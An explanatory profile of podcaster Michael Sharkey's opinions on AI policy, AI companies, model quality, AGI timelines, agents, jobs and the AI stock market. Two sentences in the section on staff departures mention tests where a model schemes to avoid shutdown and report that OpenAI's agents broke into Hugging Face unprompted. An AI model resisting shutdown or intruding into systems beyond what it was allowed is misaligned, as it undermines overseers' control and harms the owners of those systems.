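On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and to share their safety test results. No one was known to have used that many calculations at the time. GZERO Media's *Did the US steal the UK's AI thunder* points out that Biden could direct government agencies but couldn't make new law. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

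At a summit in Britain two days after Biden signed the order, 28 countries, including China, promised in the Bletchley Declaration to develop AI responsibly and to cooperate on its risks. The declaration required nothing specific of them, and GZERO Media called it more a statement of intent than "anything with teeth".

The notes to episode 39 of This Day in AI Podcast describe the Bletchley Declaration as "vague and fluffy" and raise the possibility that Biden's executive order on AI would lead to "the death of open-source models". The description is fair, although Britain also used the summit to launch what became the AI Security Institute, which now tests leading models. The fear about open models proved wrong. The order only required a study of them, and the 2024 report recommended monitoring risks without restricting releases.

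The brothers spent about 38 minutes on the two documents, but the notes are unsigned and no transcript shows what Michael said. The notes fit both his and Chris's earlier opinions.

### Since 2024

Michael has no known position on the main regulatory fights that followed, including the one over California's SB 1047. That bill would have made developers of the most expensive models test for catastrophic risks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it (Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, 2024). Michael has also made no known statement on the final EU AI Act, Australian AI policy or the recent bills in the US Congress. Many episodes have no transcript, so he may have discussed some of these topics on air.

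The podcast's regular episodes stopped in May 2026. CSIS's *Trump Signs Mythos-Inspired Executive Order After Delay* describes an order on AI innovation and security issued on 2 June and inspired by Claude Mythos Preview, the model that one of the brothers had doubted in April. In July, almost every big name in AI signed public letters on open models and American leadership, with what Willison called "one notable exception". SmarterX, which produces another AI podcast, described Anthropic as "standing alone" in that debate. In 2023, the brothers had expected the big laboratories to oppose open models together.

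Calls to slow AI development have also spread well beyond the researchers who asked for a pause in 2023. A 2025 letter from celebrities and public figures, covered by SmarterX, opposed developing superintelligence for now. On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to *They're Building Skynet!!* (Cochrane, 2026), he proposed in it giving outside evaluators the same access to AI laboratories as employees, exempting rival companies from competition law so they can agree on safety standards, and having democracies seek an understanding with China and other authoritarian states. Altman and Elon Musk backed Amodei, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind partly agreed.

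No response from Michael has surfaced. The exemption from competition law is the part most likely to bother him, because it would let the companies he mocked as a cartel coordinate legally. But he might agree with Altman on another point. Cochrane reports that Altman's two great fears are losing control of AI and seeing a single person, company or country control it. The second is close to Michael's complaint in 2023, when he thought Altman was the one seeking that control.

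## How does he judge the AI companies and the pace of progress?

Michael Sharkey distrusted OpenAI before Altman ever asked the Senate for regulation. His first big complaint, three weeks earlier, was about customers' data.

### OpenAI and its users' conversations

In late April 2023, OpenAI let ChatGPT users turn off their chat history and promised not to train its models on conversations they had while it was off. In episode 12 of the podcast, Michael took this as an admission that the company had been training on everyone else's conversations, including those of paying subscribers. Altman had said early on that OpenAI didn't train on data sent through its API. But as far as Michael knew, the company had never said whether it trained on ChatGPT conversations, and he thought that was close to lying by omission.

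He also disliked that anyone who wanted privacy had to give up their saved conversations, which he considered ChatGPT's best feature. This trade-off reminded him of how Facebook had treated its users. He suspected that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT largely to get free training data from the public.

Michael was wrong to accuse OpenAI of not telling ChatGPT users how it might use their conversations. Its public FAQ already said that it could train on the conversations and that staff might read them, and users could opt out by filling in a form. Michael admitted that he wasn't sure what the terms said. His objection to tying saved conversations to training was fairer, because a company can save a conversation without training on it. OpenAI separated the two settings in 2024.

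He said his trust in plugins, which connected ChatGPT to outside services, was "now zero" where his personal data was involved, and that he would share such data only with products that used the API. By January 2026 he had connected his own email and calendars to Simtheory, which uses APIs. That was consistent with his earlier position and suited his business, but a customer who connects an inbox to a reseller has to trust the reseller as well as the AI company.

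No known transcript records what Michael thought when OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023 and took him back five days later, or when senior staff left in 2024. The show used the heading "In Defense of Sam Altman" in November 2025, but we can't tell from the heading how much of the defence was Michael's.

He did comment on a later round of departures in February 2026, when people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within a week of each other, some with public warnings. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who objected to advertising in ChatGPT, said OpenAI was on the same path as Facebook. "We did warn you," Michael said in This Day in AI Podcast's *Am I Even Needed Anymore?* (2026).

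He was otherwise unsympathetic. He thought people who left with a dramatic warning were building a personal brand, and noted that they didn't hand back their shares. He said that safety researchers "serve no purpose" and that companies sideline them because they're annoying. He also dismissed tests in which a model schemes to avoid shutdown, because he thought the model was playing the part its testers had given it.

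The point about shares is weak because someone who publicly attacks a company they partly own is risking their own money. The point about role-play is fair for tests that give a model both a motive and the means. But a model that is role-playing with real tools can still do real damage. And five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone having told them to.

He still used OpenAI's products. In the same episode, he called one of Altman's posts "the cringiest tweet ever" and then said he'd had good experiences with Codex, the coding model Altman was boasting about.

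### Google and Anthropic

In early December 2025 OpenAI declared a "Code Red" because Google's new model, Gemini 3, had set record benchmark scores. OpenAI soon released GPT-5.2. ExoBrain's *GPT-5.2 and the contours of progress* (2025) describes its reception as mixed. Sharkey and Sharkey headed their first impressions of the model "Verbose, Overhyped, Vibe-Tuned". In other headings for that episode, they complained about GPT-5.2's tool calling, meaning its use of tools such as a search engine or file editor during a task, and promised to explain why Anthropic's models "just work better".

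The benchmark results for GPT-5.2 were less clear. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier* (2025) describes a dramatic jump in the scores OpenAI published. But on the official SWE-bench site, which scores models on fixing real software bugs, GPT-5.2 got 71.8%, behind Gemini 3 Pro at 74.2% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 74.4%.

Gemini 3 and Claude scored almost the same on that test, but Michael came to think Gemini was far worse. In This Day in AI Podcast's *Nano Banana 2 is Here! Gemini-3 Shutdown & The AI Layoff Myth* (2026), he said the decline from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 "needs to be studied". Google was about to withdraw the model, three months after it had frightened OpenAI. He admitted he had liked it for the first week or two, when he was asking for impressive things in a single prompt. It did poorly on his longer jobs because it fixed on one approach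 and used tools badly. He guessed that Google had designed it to write quick, clever search results. He had no inside knowledge, but his guess would explain why the model was better at single answers than at long tasks.

He was much happier with Google's image models. He estimated that the new Nano Banana 2 cut the price of a 20-slide presentation with ten rounds of changes from $12–15 to under $5. It also topped a public leaderboard, but he didn't trust the ranking because an OpenAI model he considered terrible came second. Such leaderboards usually reflect which picture voters prefer, but he wanted readable text and accurate charts.

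Michael credited Anthropic with two breakthroughs. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was, as he remembered it, the first model that could use several tools at once, and Opus 4.5 suddenly made agents work in late 2025. He still complained that Anthropic's models did more than he asked, whereas Codex did the bare minimum and was "mean to you about it". He said he would switch to the latest Codex once it was available to him through the API, if it was cheap enough.

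He was also ready to suspect Anthropic. In a September 2025 episode, Sharkey and Sharkey asked, "Does Anthropic Intentionally Degrade Their Models?" Two days earlier, Anthropic had explained that three bugs had made some of Claude's answers worse in August and early September, and denied ever lowering quality because of demand. So customers who noticed a decline were right, but there is no good evidence that it was deliberate.

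When the complaint came back in April 2026, Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reported another possible explanation, that people get used to a model and start noticing its flaws. Michael had wondered about this himself in February, saying "you get used to this new baseline". But it doesn't fully explain his own case, because he went back from Opus 4.7 to 4.6 that April and preferred the older model, which is stronger evidence than a vague memory that Claude used to be better.

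### The Chinese laboratories

His opinions of Chinese models also came from using them. In February 2026 he said that people had been excited about Kimi K2.5 for about 24 hours and that he doubted anyone still used it seriously. He thought Zhipu's GLM-5 might be "a bit of a paradigm shift". In very early tests he could hardly tell it from Claude Opus or Codex, though he said he might change his mind. Two weeks later he recommended it for "grunt tasks".

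The first impression had some support. *The New Open-Weights Leader, Big AI's Political Influence, Predicting Illness, Faster Reasoning*, an issue of DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reports that GLM-5 ranked first among open models on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. The dismissal of Kimi held up less well, at least as a judgment of the company behind it, whose K3 was competing with the best closed models by July.

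When Anthropic accused Chinese labs of training on Claude's answers, Michael sided with the labs. He repeated the common retort that Anthropic had also trained on copyrighted work and the whole web, and said the copiers were "sort of doing everyone a service" by making a good model's abilities freely available. He joked that the best benchmark would be to see which model China was copying.

In 2023 he was angry at OpenAI for training on people's conversations without asking them. The cases differ, since private conversations are more sensitive than a chatbot's answers, and Anthropic is a large company that can defend itself. But his argument would excuse copying from anyone who has copied others, and it ignores the cost of developing the original model. If rivals can cheaply reproduce each new model, companies have less reason to pay for the next one.

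### Testing by use

Michael explained his general method in the January 2026 episode of This Day in AI Podcast. He had spent a holiday reading boasts about AI agents on social media and felt he was falling behind. He calmed down only when he tried the tools on his own work. He noticed that the people boasting rarely showed what they had built, and that many had a course to sell.

He also recalled that when the Swedish payments company Klarna said it was replacing its business software with software of its own, he ran GPT-4o in a loop to see if it could build a customer database. He thought it got almost as far as the first drafts people were now posting with amazement. He concluded that models had improved considerably, but that much of the excitement came from better packaging.

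Working this way also taught him what jobs cost and where models go wrong. While he was developing a browser tool, one data-collection job cost $2.79. He cut that to below 30 cents by starting with a cheap model and moving up to more capable ones only when it got stuck. Another night he spent a long time working out that Opus was editing the wrong file, though he had named the right one at the start.

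The method has other weaknesses. Both brothers tested models inside Simtheory, which they were still building, and Chris sometimes couldn't tell whether it or the model had caused a failure. The newest Codex wasn't yet available through the API, so they couldn't properly compare it with Claude. More importantly, Michael's work is mostly coding, presentations and office tasks, so he might not notice even a huge advance in mathematics or hacking.

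### How far away is AGI?

In April 2023 he thought GitHub Copilot, which helps programmers write code, was the only tool that had clearly raised his productivity. He said investors were paying for "tools for the gold rush" while hardly anyone was finding gold.

That June, in another episode of This Day in AI Podcast, he discussed a paper that had brought him "back down to earth", by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders. They put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 below 1%. By this they meant AI and robots that could do nearly all human work more cheaply than people. They listed ten conditions, estimated the chance of meeting each one if the earlier ones were met, and multiplied the estimates:

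| Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Invent the algorithms | 60% |
| Find a way for AI to learn faster than people | 40% |
| Bring running costs below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Greatly expand the supply of chips and power | 46% |
| Avoid derailment by regulation | 70% |
| Avoid delays caused by AI itself | 90% |
| Avoid derailment by war | 70% |
| Avoid derailment by pandemics | 90% |
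| Avoid derailment by economic depression | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities gives about 0.4%. Michael was struck by the wars, pandemics and depressions, which he had never considered, but they matter less than he thought. The five technical conditions alone bring the chance down to about 1%, and the other conditions only lower it to 0.4%. The result is also very sensitive to the technical estimates, and would be 12% if each technical condition had an 80% chance and the other probabilities stayed the same.

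Chris made the best objections. He asked why an AI would have to learn the way people do, over 20 or 30 years, and whether it might make the remaining inventions itself once it was clever enough. If so, meeting the first condition would make the others much easier to meet. Michael said the paper had considered this, and he stood by its conclusion that AGI was probably coming but not by 2043.

He took the paper as reassurance that the world wouldn't end within 20 years, which doesn't follow. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set a very high bar that included cheap robots for physical work. An AI could fall short of it and still be dangerous or put many office workers out of a job.

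The show returned to the question with "Is AI Slowing Down?" in November 2024 and "AGI Reality Check" in June 2025. Michael's next clear estimate came in February 2026, when he said he didn't think AI was about to improve itself out of control and kill everyone. "I put that around 20 years," he said. He had also been thinking in terms of 20 years in 2023, so in his view almost three years of progress had apparently not brought the danger closer. He gave no calculation for the figure, and his repeating it suggests he meant "not soon".

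### Agents and the last 5%

Many in the industry had called 2025 the year of agents, and that December the brothers spent eight minutes discussing what had gone wrong. In January Michael said he found agents "incredibly painful" on any hard problem in a large code base. He was happy to delegate research or a routine report, but for most work he preferred to go back and forth with the AI, partly because he often didn't know what he wanted until he was halfway through.

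By mid-February Michael was writing almost no code by hand. Chris asked, "Am I even needed anymore?", and Michael described a similar unease. He caught himself thinking of tasks he could be sending to agents while he was with his family. He had swollen tendons from too much typing, so he had started dictating commands. He had tried running about six jobs at once but had mostly gone back to one.

He still thought people were "getting a bit too excited". He said agents got 95% of a job done very quickly, but the last 5% could take a long time. He compared this to Tesla's self-driving software, which handles most roads impressively but struggles with rare situations. He expected the effect on the economy to take five to ten years because big companies are slow to adopt technology and even slower to change people's jobs.

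The Remote Labor Index is a good test of the 95% argument, because an almost finished job counts as a failure. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025. They gave agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of them, so Michael's doubts that winter were well founded. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

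That is a sixteenfold rise in 13 months, and it makes his forecast about the last 5% look too pessimistic. But agents still fail most of the projects. Freelance projects also come with written instructions, while an employee often has to work out what the problem is. His forecast about the economy could still be right, since companies can take years to use what a model can already do.

The last regular episode of This Day in AI Podcast was about whether GPT-5.5 had overtaken Claude Opus, so Michael's verdict on later models is unknown.

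### Jobs

In June 2023 Michael said that people predict the end of work whenever a big new technology arrives, and that "more jobs are created". History mostly supports him, but the new jobs don't always go to the people who lost the old ones.

In September 2025, This Day in AI Podcast covered a Stanford paper by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, who used American payroll records to compare occupations. They found that since late 2022, employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed jobs. Employment among older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. Michael's reaction is not known.

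When Block, the payments company run by Jack Dorsey, cut about 4,000 jobs in February 2026 and credited AI, Michael didn't believe it. He thought Dorsey ran "bloated" companies, and said Elon Musk had cut about 70% of Twitter's staff without harm. He argued that investors would normally see cutting almost half a workforce as a sign of trouble, so blaming AI made it sound like good news. Chris added that no company could have measured so quickly which people it no longer needed.

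Twitter is a poor example because it lost about half its advertising revenue after Musk took over, though the staff cuts weren't the only cause. The suspicion about motives is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out AI as a factor.

Michael went further and said AI was still "so far away" from replacing whole knowledge workers that the idea was laughable. So far, the national figures support his view. The AI Daily Brief's *Why AI Hasn't Increased Unemployment, According to Anthropic* (2026) covers a July essay in which Anthropic economist Peter McCrory argued that AI had not materially raised US unemployment, then 4.2%. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion. The Stanford result can also be true, because young people in a few occupations are too small a group to move the national rate much.

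He expected AI to make people work more. He cited a *Harvard Business Review* article that found employees who used AI took on extra tasks and became more tired. The finding matched his own experience, but the research covered only one technology company, with about 200 employees.

He was open to replacing people whose jobs the law protects. In the episode about Block, he suggested that a country could get ahead by letting AI handle conveyancing, the legal work of transferring property, and telling conveyancers to find new jobs. He assumed they would move on to something more important. He had just explained that people still pay lawyers, even though AI can draft a contract, because they can sue a lawyer who gets it wrong. A country that handed conveyancing to AI would therefore have to decide who pays for its mistakes.

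### Subscription software and the bubble

Investors feared that AI would destroy companies that rent out software. The Artificial Intelligence Show's *SaaSpocalypse, Claude Super Bowl Ad, SpaceX Acquires xAI & Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) put the loss in software companies' market value at $300 billion by early February. Anthropic had alarmed the market further by releasing add-ons for legal, financial and sales work. Michael read them and found text files of instructions, which any firm could improve on by describing its own procedures to an AI.

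Michael thought few companies would want to build and maintain their own version of a product like Jira, which teams use to track their work. He said subscription prices would fall and customers would leave software companies that didn't let AI agents use their products. Chris added that old software contains years of small fixes that a newcomer would have to rediscover. These are good arguments, but Michael was running a subscription company and knew they might sound self-serving. He said they weren't "copium", slang for a comforting story. The show's line about the death of every $99-a-month tool came only a week later.

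The show also discussed an AI bubble in November 2025, but again Michael's answer isn't known. His clearest remarks on AI investment are from April 2023, when the database company Pinecone had just raised $100 million to give AI a long-term memory. Michael asked whether models that could read much longer prompts would make such databases pointless, and said he would find it hard to invest while the technology was changing so fast.

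AI shares fell sharply in autumn 2026. The Nasdaq dropped 5.5% on 5 November, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. Reuters reported that investors worried about financing, the returns on AI spending and possible limits on building data centres.

Investors feared in February that AI would work too well for software companies to survive, and in November that AI companies wouldn't earn back what they had spent. Both fears could prove justified, because a technology can be very useful and still lose money for the people who pay to develop it. Michael gave a reason to expect such losses when he said in February that customers had "zero loyalty" and simply moved to whichever company had the best model.
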